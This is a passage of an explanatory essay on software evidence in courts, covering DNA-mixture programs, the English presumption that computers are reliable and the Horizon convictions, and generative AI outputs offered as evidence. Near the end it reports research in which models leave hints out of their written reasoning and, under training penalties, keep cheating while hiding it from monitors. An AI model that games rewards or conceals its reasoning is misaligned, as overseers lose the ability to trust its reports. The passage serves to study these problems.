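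This is a good argument for reading code, because anyone who read it could have seen the rule. Testing might have revealed that some results had changed between versions, but only if someone had thought to compare them.

Early in its opinion, the court stated that analysts had discovered the STRmix errors after the developers had to reveal the code. Later, it accepted that testing had found them first. Two weeks after the ruling, STRmix (2021) published a reply that reported 14 coding errors in released versions. People noticed three of them because a result looked odd. Users or developers found the other eleven by calculating intermediate results separately and comparing them with the program's. Outside experts had inspected the code three times by then and had found none of the 14, although some were present at the time.

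The reply also corrected the account of the Queensland error, which briefs in *Pickett* had described as producing false results in 60 cases. Laboratory analysts found the error while using the program. Queensland amended 24 witness statements, all before the cases reached court, and some gave the same number as before because Australian laboratories capped reported figures at 100 billion. STRmix has an obvious interest in this version, but it is specific about how each group of errors was found, and the court's own concession matches it on the main point.

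The two sides also disagreed about what Adams had learned from reading STRmix's code. A judge in Washington State wrote that Adams had identified potential issues that "negatively affected the functioning of the software". But in the testimony that STRmix quoted, Adams said only that he had learned important things from the code that he couldn't have learned elsewhere. A confidentiality order prevented him from explaining what they were. When an expert reads code under such an order, the expert may find something important, but other defendants and scientists can't find out what it was or judge whether it mattered.

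### Reading the code and testing the program

The main argument in *Pickett* for reading the code was that a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with. The court reasoned that if nobody can check the answer, the closest substitute is to check that the program carries out the science correctly. Two computer scientists, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, added that a program can give correct results for every sample in a study and a wrong result for one that differs slightly. Only a third breath could trigger the Alcotest's buffer overflow, for example.

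Reading the code can't supply the missing true value either. It can show whether a program does what its designers intended, and both programs in Thompson's case may have done so. Judging whether the designers chose a good model requires testing. Laboratories can mix DNA from known people and check whether the program gives high numbers for contributors and low numbers for non-contributors.

STRmix's supporters have a great deal of this evidence. The Monmouth County Prosecutor told the court in *Caneiro* that 89 US laboratory systems were using the program and had each validated it. John Buckleton, one of its developers, testified to more than 9 billion comparisons between mixtures and people who had not contributed to them, of which he had published over 100 million. By then the list of known coding errors had grown to 15, but Buckleton knew of no case in which STRmix had strongly implicated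 the wrong person. Much of this testing is not independent, because it comes from the developers and from laboratories that use the program. The prosecutor's reply to that complaint, "If not them, then who?", is a fair practical point, since few outsiders have the time or data for work on this scale.

People found eleven of STRmix's 14 errors by recalculating intermediate steps, a method somewhere between reading the code and testing it. Nobody can recompute the whole answer by hand, but people can recompute parts of it if they can see what the program did along the way. Adams had asked for something close to this in *Pickett*. He wanted to run the code as well as look at it, which the company's terms would have prevented.

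Access also has to lead to an actual review. In *Caneiro*, Heimdahl and Adams were among the defence witnesses, and the computer scientists argued that STRmix needed a comprehensive review before a court could rely on it. Lemieux observed that none of them had completed one for the hearing. They had only read the program's supporting documents and found them lacking. After twelve days of testimony and argument, he ruled that STRmix was reliable. By then New Jersey had replaced *Frye* in criminal cases with a broader test that considers error rates, publication and standards as well as general acceptance.

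### Who can check the programs now

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made the most ambitious attempt at an outside assessment. In a 2021 draft review, it concluded that outsiders had too little public data to judge how reliable DNA mixture interpretation was, including with these programs, and it encouraged laboratories to publish their validation data. NIST received 63 sets of comments on the draft, totaling almost 450 pages. In December 2024, it released the final version (NIST, 2024), with newer studies and updated results from proficiency tests of DNA analysts.

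The draft's complaint differs from the one in *Pickett*. Publishing validation data would let an outside scientist check a laboratory's accuracy claims without seeing any code, and it would not reveal a company's trade secrets. A public laboratory seems to have no good commercial reason to withhold such data.

US courts have mostly moved away from requiring disclosure of the code. In the Michigan case in which Amber Smith testified, the trial judge excluded the STRmix result, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in 2021. In March 2026 another federal appeals court upheld the use of TrueAllele in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026). According to the National Law Review, the court rejected the defendant's claim to the source code because the existing independent testing was sufficient. FindLaw reported that the judges treated the hidden code as a reason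 for jurors to be cautious about the evidence, not as a reason to exclude it. This is difficult for jurors, who have to decide how cautious to be without knowing what the code contains.

Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) lists more than fifty rulings that admitted TrueAllele after a challenge, and the company had won all nine appeals. New York courts have also become less willing to reconsider whether STRmix is admissible. Judge Karen Gopee refused to hold a *Frye* hearing on a 2025 motion in which the defendant argued that scientists did not accept the program for DNA mixtures from five or more people.

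Defendants have had more success challenging a particular use of the software. In *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a 2025 case described by NACDL, a federal judge excluded DNA evidence from a comforter that six biological relatives had used. Relatives share many alleles, which makes their DNA much harder to separate. The judge also found gaps in the laboratory's capabilities, and the government had not given the laboratory facts it needed. The defence could make all of these points without seeing the software's code.

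Access still depends on which program the laboratory used. Defence experts can inspect STRmix's code if they sign a confidentiality agreement. Cybergenetics lets either side run TrueAllele on test data, but has fought to keep control over how anyone sees the code. An expert needs no permission to use EuroForMix and can run it on the same data as the prosecution. That gives the defence a second opinion, but doesn't show how TrueAllele reached the prosecution's result.

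These arguments all concern the last program in the process. In *Caneiro*, Lemieux treated the earlier steps, which turn a sample into a chart of peaks, as settled and outside the scope of the hearing, but those steps also rely on software. In August 2026, Forensic's *Security Flaw Left Popular DNA Software Vulnerable to Hacking for 30 Years* reported that researchers had found a flaw in the Applied Biosystems program that most American crime laboratories use to read DNA evidence. The flaw would let someone alter the program's output files almost undetectably. This doesn't mean that anyone has done so, but a DNA-mixture program would analyse an altered file just as it would a genuine one.

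## What happens when the law presumes that a computer is right?

The American disputes over breath analyzers and DNA programs were mostly about how much of the machine a defendant could examine. English law raises the question of who has to produce a reason to doubt the machine before anyone examines it. Until 2000, a party relying on a computer document in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had worked properly. Since then, courts have presumed that it worked properly unless there is evidence that it might not have.

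### From certificate to presumption

The stricter rule was section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, quoted in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Before using a computer-produced document to prove a fact, a party had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate, and that the computer had been operating properly or any fault had not affected the document. Section 69 reversed the older common law rule, described by the lawyer David Allen Green in *Computer says guilty* (2023), that courts presumed mechanical instruments were in order unless there was evidence to the contrary.

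Section 69 was easier to satisfy than it seems, because a certificate signed by someone responsible for the computer was usually enough. In a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted the evidence of a store detective who knew how the tills worked but was no computer expert. The section also led to some unhelpful arguments. In one case, the clock on a breath analyzer was wrong by more than an hour, and a dispute over whether this meant the machine had not been "operating properly" reached the Lords, who held that the clock had no bearing on the alcohol reading.

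In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69. According to the Law Gazette, it considered that the section "serves no useful purpose". It thought most computer errors either show up immediately or come from wrong data, which proof that the machine was running properly doesn't reveal. Networks had also made that proof harder to supply, because someone who receives a printout may know nothing about the distant computer that produced it.

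The Commission saw that a defendant might have no idea how a machine worked. It said courts should not expect people to produce more evidence than someone in their position could, so very little might be enough to displace the presumption. The prosecution would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer had worked. The Commission predicted that "such a regime would work fairly". *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, from Bentham's Gaze, argues that the Post Office cases proved this prediction wrong.

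Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999 without replacing it. When the repeal took effect in 2000, the old presumption that mechanical instruments were working properly covered computers too. Courts had applied it to instruments such as speedometers and traffic lights, whose faults other people can often notice. The Post Office was then installing an accounting system whose faults could be invisible to its users.

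### How a shortfall became a conviction

The system was Horizon, which Fujitsu ran for the Post Office. Most post office branches belong to self-employed sub-postmasters, who run them under contract. Horizon recorded each sale, deposit and withdrawal and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the Post Office generally expected the sub-postmaster to pay the difference, known as a shortfall.

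In 2015, a Horizon fault at Dalmellington, in Scotland, created a shortfall that existed only in the software. A user was recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash, but the screen didn't move on after they pressed Enter. They pressed it again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. Horizon's records now showed £32,000 where there was only £8,000, a shortfall of £24,000. Recounting the cash could not reveal the mistake, because the cash was correct.

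Sub-postmasters who disputed a shortfall still had to accept Horizon's figure at the end of the period to keep trading. Some who couldn't pay declared cash they did not have, which was itself the offence of false accounting. The Post Office, which brought most of these prosecutions privately, could then charge them with theft for the shortfall and false accounting for the declaration. It charged Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, with stealing about £36,000, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop the theft charge.

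Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) reports that more than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, a rise from about eight a year to more than fifty. The Post Office could read this as evidence that the new software was exposing thefts that had gone undetected under paper accounts, but the same rise would also be expected if the software was reporting losses that didn't exist. No single trial could settle which explanation was right, because each court saw only one branch at a time. Many sub-postmasters later recalled the Post Office's helpline telling them that nobody else was having problems.

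### Why defendants could not rebut the presumption

Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes the threshold for rebutting the presumption as low in principle. But in the Horizon cases, sub-postmasters did not have the evidence that could have met it. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and its engineers could examine the detailed record of what a branch terminal had done. The Post Office could ask Fujitsu for this material. Sub-postmasters were convinced that the money had never been there, but they had only a terminal and some printed summaries as evidence.

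English prosecutors have a duty to follow reasonable lines of inquiry and to disclose material that might undermine their case. But the presumption weakened that duty in practice, because a prosecutor who can take the computer's reliability for granted has little reason to look for its faults. If the defendant then asks for the error records without naming an error, the request looks speculative, but the defendant needs those records to justify the request.

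Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, came closer than most to escaping this circle. She had an expert, and her lawyers asked the court to stop the case because they had not received the material they needed. The court refused. At her trial in 2010, a Fujitsu engineer testified about Horizon, so the prosecution had a sponsoring witness who actually knew the system. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Three years later, a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that the engineer had failed to disclose faults he knew about. Cross-examination can bring out what a witness knows, but a lawyer who has never seen an error log doesn't know what to ask about it.

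Many other defendants pleaded guilty, so no court decided how little evidence would have rebutted the presumption. The Law Commission's safeguard depended on a contested trial, but even before trial the presumption affected what lawyers advised and which plea bargains looked sensible.

### What the error records showed

The material came out after about 550 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office together, with a commercial funder paying for experts and lawyers. Even then, the Post Office resisted disclosing the known-error log. In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. He also found that the original version, which branches used until 2010, was not remotely robust, and that its replacement was better but still had significant faults.

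He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete a branch's transaction data remotely, without the sub-postmaster knowing. In the original system, they could add a transaction that looked as if it had come from the branch. The Post Office had denied for years that this was possible. The finding mattered even where nobody had used the access, because the prosecutions assumed that someone in the branch had done whatever Horizon attributed to it.

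In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 of the 42 appellants in *Hamilton v Post Office*. In those 39 cases, Horizon's data had been essential to the prosecution and there was no independent proof that any money was missing. The court held that the Post Office had known of serious doubts about Horizon but had failed to investigate them properly or disclose them. These failures had made a fair trial impossible, and were so serious that bringing the prosecutions at all was an affront to the conscience of the court. The court dismissed the other three appeals because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to those convictions. In May 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions without requiring individual appeals.

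The court said that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on the screen as a real loss and leaving the accused to prove that it wasn't. The presumption does not permit this, because it only lets a court assume that a computer was working. The prosecution must still prove that the defendant took the money. But in practice, once everyone had accepted Horizon's figure, the prosecution often had very little left to prove.

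### Correct information, wrong total

A second English rule, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, covers statements by a machine that depend for their accuracy on information a person supplied, directly or indirectly. A criminal court can't use such a statement as evidence of a fact unless someone proves that the information was accurate. The section doesn't affect the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set or calibrated.

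Suppose a clerk types £800 for an £80 deposit. Horizon's total for the day depends on that entry, so a prosecutor relying on the total should have to prove that the entries were right. If the clerk instead types £80 and the program records it twice, the information was accurate and section 129 is satisfied, but the total is still wrong. The error happened in the program's processing, which only the presumption covers. Dalmellington is harder to classify, because a court could describe the extra key presses as bad input or as the result of a bad program.

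So the rule deals with the kind of error that worried the Law Commission most, but does little about software faults. It could still have helped in some Horizon cases, because a transaction that a Fujitsu engineer inserted was also information supplied by a person. A prosecutor required to prove that the transaction was accurate would first have had to find out that it existed.

### The review and its boundaries

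The Ministry of Justice opened a review of the presumption in January 2025 and took evidence until April. It proposed to cover evidence that software generates, including the output of accounting programs, fraud and plagiarism detectors and AI. It proposed to exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs, phone extraction reports and breathalyser readouts.

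The breathalyser doesn't belong on that list. The Alcotest in New Jersey did more than record, because it weighted its infrared measurements and adjusted its fuel-cell result before it reported a number. The better reason to exclude breathalysers is that they already have their own system of approval and calibration. The dividing line would then be whether someone has tested the machine independently, and Horizon clearly would not be excluded.

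By February 2026 the ministry had still not announced a reform, and Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have brought back a rule like section 69. The minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption "can create an enormous obstacle for defendants". But she warned in her reply (Parallel Parliament, *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*) that such a broad rule could bring the criminal courts to a standstill, since it would cover text messages, driving-licence records and medical notes as well as complex accounting software. She saw a much better case for reform where a conviction rests solely or mainly on computer evidence.

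Chakrabarti returned in March with a narrower version. It would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew it after the minister offered to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt, but called it absurd that the law would keep treating computers as reliable when people know they often aren't. The bill became law in April without the change.

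On 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers concerned. According to the committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), the draft is meant to promote compliance with section 129 and with section 117, which governs business records. The next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, did not change the part of the rules on hearsay.

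This is a modest response to Horizon. Better compliance with section 129 would usefully make prosecutors separate what people typed from what the program worked out, but it would not require anyone to show that the program worked it out correctly. Procedural rules probably can't go much further, because the presumption is part of the common law. In the committee's *12 June 2026 minutes*, its members agreed that their rules could not determine when expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law.

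### The cost of proof

The argument for keeping some presumption is stronger than Horizon suggests. Almost every criminal case now includes computer evidence, and nearly all of it is accurate enough for its purpose. If prosecutors had to prove that every phone and database was sound, they would spend a lot of money proving things nobody doubts, and defendants could use the requirement to delay cases they expected to lose. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a submission to the ministry's review, treats the presumption as a time-saving measure that was not designed for all electronic evidence. On that view, it should not apply when the time saved is not worth the risk.

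Bringing back section 69 would also protect defendants less than campaigners hope. Before Horizon, some branches used a simpler accounting program called Capture, which the Post Office supplied. They used it in the 1990s, when section 69 still required proof that the computer worked. But when nobody has looked for errors, it is easy to find someone to certify that they have seen none. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Beamish telling the House of Lords in March that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal to reach the Court of Appeal. If the Capture convictions turn out to be wrong, they happened despite section 69.

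The government believes the Horizon convictions came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which changing the presumption could not prevent, according to the technology news site DIGIT. No rule of evidence guarantees honesty, but the presumption made these failures easier because it let the Post Office win cases without producing the records it was failing to examine.

After a justice minister asked for suggestions in 2020, the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including Mason, recommended a two-stage solution that would not require anyone to prove that every computer is sound. First, the party relying on a computer would disclose records that a competent operator should already have, such as the log of known errors, security audits and the controls on who can change the data. If those records were in good order, the case could usually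 go ahead on the assumption that the computer worked. If they were missing or gave grounds for concern, that party would have to prove that no fault was likely to have affected the evidence.

This way, a defendant no longer has to guess at a fault before seeing the log. The burden is also much lighter than it first appears, because the same records serve every case that depends on the same system. One properly kept Horizon file could have served hundreds of prosecutions, much as New Jersey's single review of the Alcotest served thousands of drivers. If an operator keeps no error log, the gap counts against the party relying on the computer, whereas under the presumption it helps that party.

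Someone still has to read the records. Horizon's error log ran to thousands of entries, and in *Bates* it took well-funded experts to connect them to branch accounts. A defendant on legal aid might receive the whole log and be no better off. Disclosure also depends on the honesty of whoever holds the records. The Massachusetts breath-test office, for example, withheld records of hundreds of failed calibrations despite a court order. An outside audit would help with both problems, since the auditor could read the log once for everyone and compare it with the system itself.

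Error logs are also less informative about some kinds of software. Horizon's bugs were mistakes that an engineer could find, describe and correct. A learned model can give a wrong answer without a mistake in its code, so its operator could honestly disclose an empty log. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, argue for putting the burden on the prosecution, especially for black-box systems. The limits of error logs are a good reason to treat those systems differently. The first stage for black-box systems would need to include evidence of how often the system is wrong on cases like the one before the court.

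Other legal systems already require more of the party relying on a computer. US federal courts can require evidence that a process produces accurate results, and US rule-makers have proposed a stricter test for some AI output. EU product liability law presumes in some circumstances that a producer's product is defective. In the March debate, also recorded by Parallel Parliament, Arbuthnot read from a letter in which the minister described the rules in other countries. According to the letter, France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, Germany requires formal testing of some systems, and India has a statutory procedure for authenticating electronic records. Arbuthnot pointed out that criminal courts in those countries had continued to function. A short summary in a letter can't show how strictly judges there apply the rules, but it weakens the claim that a tougher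 rule must be unworkable.

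## Can a generative model's words serve as evidence?

A breath analyzer, a DNA program and an accounting system each do one job, so people can test them on that job. A generative model produces text, images or video in response to almost any request, and the result often passes for a person's work. Courts have had few chances to rule on such material. In the early cases, it mattered a great deal whether someone could separate the human's part of the output from the model's.

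### The video in *Horcasitas*

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of her brother addressed the court and forgave his killer. Gault (2026) reported in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* that Wales had written the words herself. The video opened with an explanation that AI had recreated Pelkey, whereas a deepfake is passed off as real.

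The judge, Todd Lang, said "I loved that AI" and called the forgiveness genuine. He then imposed the maximum sentence of ten and a half years. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

On September 30, 2026, in *State v. Horcasitas*, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The judges compared the video with photographs, from an earlier murder case, of a police officer's children at his grave. The photographs had come close to being too emotional for a sentencing hearing, but they recorded something that happened, whereas the video showed what Wales imagined her brother would say.

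The court's main objection was that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between a family's belief about what the victim would have said and the victim's own voice. If Wales had said that her brother would have forgiven Horcasitas, Lang could have weighed it as a sister's opinion. When the video presented the same idea in Pelkey's likeness and voice, Lang spoke of "his obvious forgiveness", as if Pelkey had expressed it.

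The state argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and believed he would have said these things, and because they were consistent with a statement he had actually written. The state and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited to her, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The judges answered that "no disclaimer could cure that error" and pointed to a line in which the figure called the video a true representation of who Pelkey was. Their reasoning is convincing for this video because that line undercut the disclaimer, but it is less clear that it would exclude a video without such a line.

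The finding on prejudice is harder to accept. Wales did say, "Our goal was to make the judge cry," in PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025). But the avatar offered forgiveness, and Lang remarked that he hadn't heard a request for the maximum sentence. The video was also a small part of the hearing. Martinson (2025), in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, counted nearly 50 written statements and ten spoken ones.

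The appeals court acknowledged that the record did not show exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but had no doubt that it had played a role. Because Horcasitas had not objected at the hearing, he had to show fundamental error, as Brown (2026) explained in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, and the court held that he had. Lang may have found a victim who forgives more admirable, and his death therefore a greater loss, but this is a guess.

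This case was easy in one respect, because everyone knew who had written the words. Wales told Gault that she was willing to read the same script herself at the new hearing. Without the generated face and voice, the court has an ordinary statement by a person who can explain why she believes it. In most generated material, a person's statement can't be separated so easily from what the model produced.

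### A calculation without the working

In October 2024 Jonathan Schopf, a judge in Saratoga County, New York, decided *Matter of Weber*, a dispute over a trust that owned property on Cat Island in the Bahamas. The beneficiary said the trustee should have sold the property years earlier. His expert, a Mr. Ranson, estimated what the trust would have gained by selling it for $250,000 in 2004 and investing the money in a Vanguard index fund. Ranson cross-checked his figures with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. According to the opinion, he couldn't recall what he had typed into it, what sources it had used or how it had reached its answer.

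Schopf ran the calculation himself by typing the same question into Copilot on three court computers. He got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. He accepted that the differences were not large, but thought that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question.

Copilot's three answers differ by about 0.3 percent, which is a weak reason to reject them. STRmix also gives slightly different results when an analyst runs it twice, and courts accept it. A better objection is that three similar answers can all be wrong. Each implies that the fund grew by about 8.65 percent a year, and anyone could compare that rate with the fund's published returns. That check would have tested the number without requiring the court to decide whether Copilot is reliable.

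The outcome did not depend on the chatbot, because Schopf had already rejected Ranson's calculations for other reasons, including that he had used the wrong period and had left out the $485,000 the trust received when it finally sold the property. Schopf still held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, and that it should go through a *Frye* hearing on whether the method is generally accepted. Ranson had insisted that experts in his field accepted the use of Copilot, but he could not name a publication that supported this. Schopf contrasted this with *Wakefield*, the New York case on TrueAllele, in which experts had explained the program's mathematics at a full hearing.

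*Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog about the ruling, objected that none of this needed a special rule for AI. An expert who calculates returns in a spreadsheet should hand over the spreadsheet so that the other side can check the numbers, and an expert who uses a chatbot should hand over the queries for the same reason. This explains well what went wrong in *Weber*, but disclosure accomplishes less with a chatbot. A spreadsheet contains the formulas that produced the answer, whereas a chat record contains a question and an answer, and any working shown between them may not be what produced the answer.

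### Pixels that no camera recorded

In *State v. Puloka*, a murder case in Washington State, the defence wanted to show the jury a clearer version of a bystander's ten-second phone video of a shooting. Its expert, a videographer, had processed the video with an AI tool from Topaz Labs. Joshua Puloka claimed he had been trying to calm a fight and fired in self-defence, and his lawyers hoped the video would support this.

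The prosecution's expert, forensic video analyst Grant Fredericks, testified that the tool had added about sixteen times as many pixels as the original contained. More than nine in ten pixels in the enhanced version therefore came from the program. Any method of enlarging an image adds pixels, so that alone does not disqualify the tool. Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka* describes the accepted methods that Fredericks compared it with. The simplest, called nearest neighbour, gives each new pixel the colour of the closest original one. An analyst can repeat the process in another program and get the same picture.

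A machine-learning tool instead fills the gaps with detail like that in its training videos. The result may look sharper because the program has added an edge that the camera never captured. Fredericks said that objects in the enhanced video had changed shape and colour. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* recounts that the defence's expert did not know which videos the tool had been trained on or whether it used generative AI, and that he agreed its algorithms were opaque.

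Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video in March 2024. He found that forensic video analysts had not accepted the method and that it used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". Gizmodo also quotes his concern that the video would muddle the eyewitness testimony and lead to a "trial within a trial" about how the tool worked.

The ruling harmed Puloka's defence less than it might have, because the original video was already in evidence and another defence expert could base his testimony on it. A single trial judge made the ruling, so it does not bind other courts, but its logic applies beyond video. If a court still has the original of a record that a model has transformed, it can use the original, and nobody needs to vouch for what the model added.

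### Who wrote the police report?

Some police departments now use generative AI to draft officers' reports. According to the California legislature's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the software generates a draft from the officer's body camera audio, and the officer then reviews and finalises the draft. Supporters say this saves officers time.

California regulated AI-assisted police reports through SB 524 (*Penal Code section 13663*). Police agencies must have a policy requiring any report written with AI to name each AI program used and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer who prepared the report must sign it. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, by signing, the officer verifies that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.

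The agency must also keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* lists two further rules. An audit trail must show who used the AI, who edited the report and what footage the program used, and the draft does not count as the officer's statement. The last rule is useful because US lawyers can challenge a witness with an earlier statement that contradicts their testimony. Without it, a lawyer could challenge an officer with words that no person had written.

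In one way, the officer is a better witness than anyone who testified about the DNA programs. Amber Smith could not vouch for how STRmix reached its number, but an officer who was at the scene can describe what happened without relying on the software. However, the officer reads the draft first, and a fluent account can reshape a memory. Afterwards, the officer may be unable to tell what they remember from what they read.

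Suppose a draft states that a driver refused to get out of the car, when the recording contains only an unclear "no". If the officer signs the report without changing that sentence, it might reflect what the officer saw, or it might be the model's interpretation of one word. The digital-rights group EFF, which supported the bill, values the first draft because judges and defence lawyers can compare it with the final report and see which parts the officer wrote. But the comparison cannot show whether the officer checked the sentences that stayed the same, so a defence lawyer would also need the recording.

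The signature is only as reliable as the review behind it. Marc Dennis, who calibrated New Jersey's breath analyzers, also signed certificates that he had followed every step. Many defendants plead guilty based on a police report, so nobody questions the officer about it.

### Asking the model again

A chatbot, unlike a breath analyzer, can respond to questions. A sceptical lawyer's simplest test would be to ask the same question again, as Schopf did, but it is normal for a chatbot's answer to change.

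A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a score. The program converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens and T is a setting called temperature. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the program picks the first one 73 percent of the time. At 0.5 it picks it 88 percent of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero it picks it almost always. Each choice affects the scores at the next step, so one different token early on can lead to a very different answer.

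Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but answers may still vary. Computers round numbers slightly, and the rounding can depend on how many other requests the server is processing. When two tokens are nearly tied, these small differences can change which one the model picks. The company may also have updated the model, or a chatbot that searches the web may have found different pages.

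Repeating a query properly therefore requires its exact wording, the conversation before it, the model's version and settings, and any documents it retrieved. Ranson had not kept even the wording. An expert who had all of these records could run the query a hundred times. If the answers varied widely, a court would have good reason to distrust the one in evidence. Consistent answers would not show that it was correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

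### Asking the model why

Schopf also came close to cross-examining Copilot. He asked it whether it was accurate and reliable, and whether its calculations were good enough for court. It replied "You bet" to the question about reliability, but recommended that experts verify anything meant for a court. He concluded that Copilot's developers recognised that it needed human supervision.

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, the philosopher Kristina Šekrst (2026) argues that a machine's statement about itself is evidence for what it reports only if the statement is really about the machine that produced it and depends on the state it describes. "You bet" fails the second condition unless Copilot would have replied differently had it been unreliable, and nothing suggests that it would have. But a model's stock phrases can be good evidence of how its developers trained it, so Schopf's conclusion about the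 developers was sounder than it might seem.

Šekrst tested where such statements come from in two families of models whose developers had published the training data and intermediate versions. The models' standard denials of being conscious were almost absent from the trillions of tokens of general text used in the first stage of training, but common in the example conversations used later. For one model, those conversations came to about 0.6 billion tokens, against 4 trillion in the first stage. Removing the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak changed how the models described themselves more than any rewording of the question did. These results show how easily training and formatting can determine what a model writes about itself. They don't directly measure how well a current chatbot explains its work, because the models were small and the questions were about consciousness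 rather than the reasons for an answer.

A model asked why it gave an answer has no log of its own processing to look up. It generates the explanation the same way it generated the answer, by predicting what text should come next, with the earlier conversation as input. Some traces of the earlier calculation may influence the new text, but nothing guarantees that the explanation describes that calculation. A model can produce a plausible reason because the text fits the request, which is also why it can produce an invented citation in a court filing.

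In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic report that a model correctly added 36 and 59 but wrongly described how it had done so. By examining its internal activity, they found that one part of the model had estimated the rough size of the sum while another had worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

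Cross-examination can make this worse. Lawyers use leading questions to pin down an evasive witness, but language models tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. If a lawyer asks a chatbot whether it overlooked the fund's fees, it may well apologise even if it had included them. A second lawyer could probably get it to defend the original figure.

### What written reasoning leaves out

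Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning looks more promising as evidence than an explanation produced afterwards, because it can affect the answer. Researchers have tested how complete the reasoning is by giving models a reason to choose a particular answer and checking whether they mention it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39 percent. The reasoning that left out the hint was, on average, longer than the reasoning that mentioned it.

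Those models are now old, but the problem persists, and training can make it worse. In October 2026, Google's "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" described a training run in which developers had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61 percent less often, but this did not mean it took fewer. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. Google cited this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had deliberately produced a similar effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). When they penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it kept cheating but revealed the intention less often.

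These results mean that two models could produce equally respectable reasoning but differ greatly in how much they leave out, depending on a training decision that no one in court knows about. A reader can't tell from the text which model left out more. The researchers could detect the omissions only because they had planted the hint or had another way to identify the shortcut. Neither result shows how often ordinary models hide shortcuts.

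For a court, this makes written reasoning more useful for attacking an answer than for supporting it. If the reasoning shows that the model used the wrong year or guessed a figure, the other side has something specific to check. Reasoning that shows no errors is only weak evidence that the model made none. A party that relies on a model's answer should still disclose any written reasoning, but shouldn't present it as testimony about how the model reached the answer.

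### Looking inside the model

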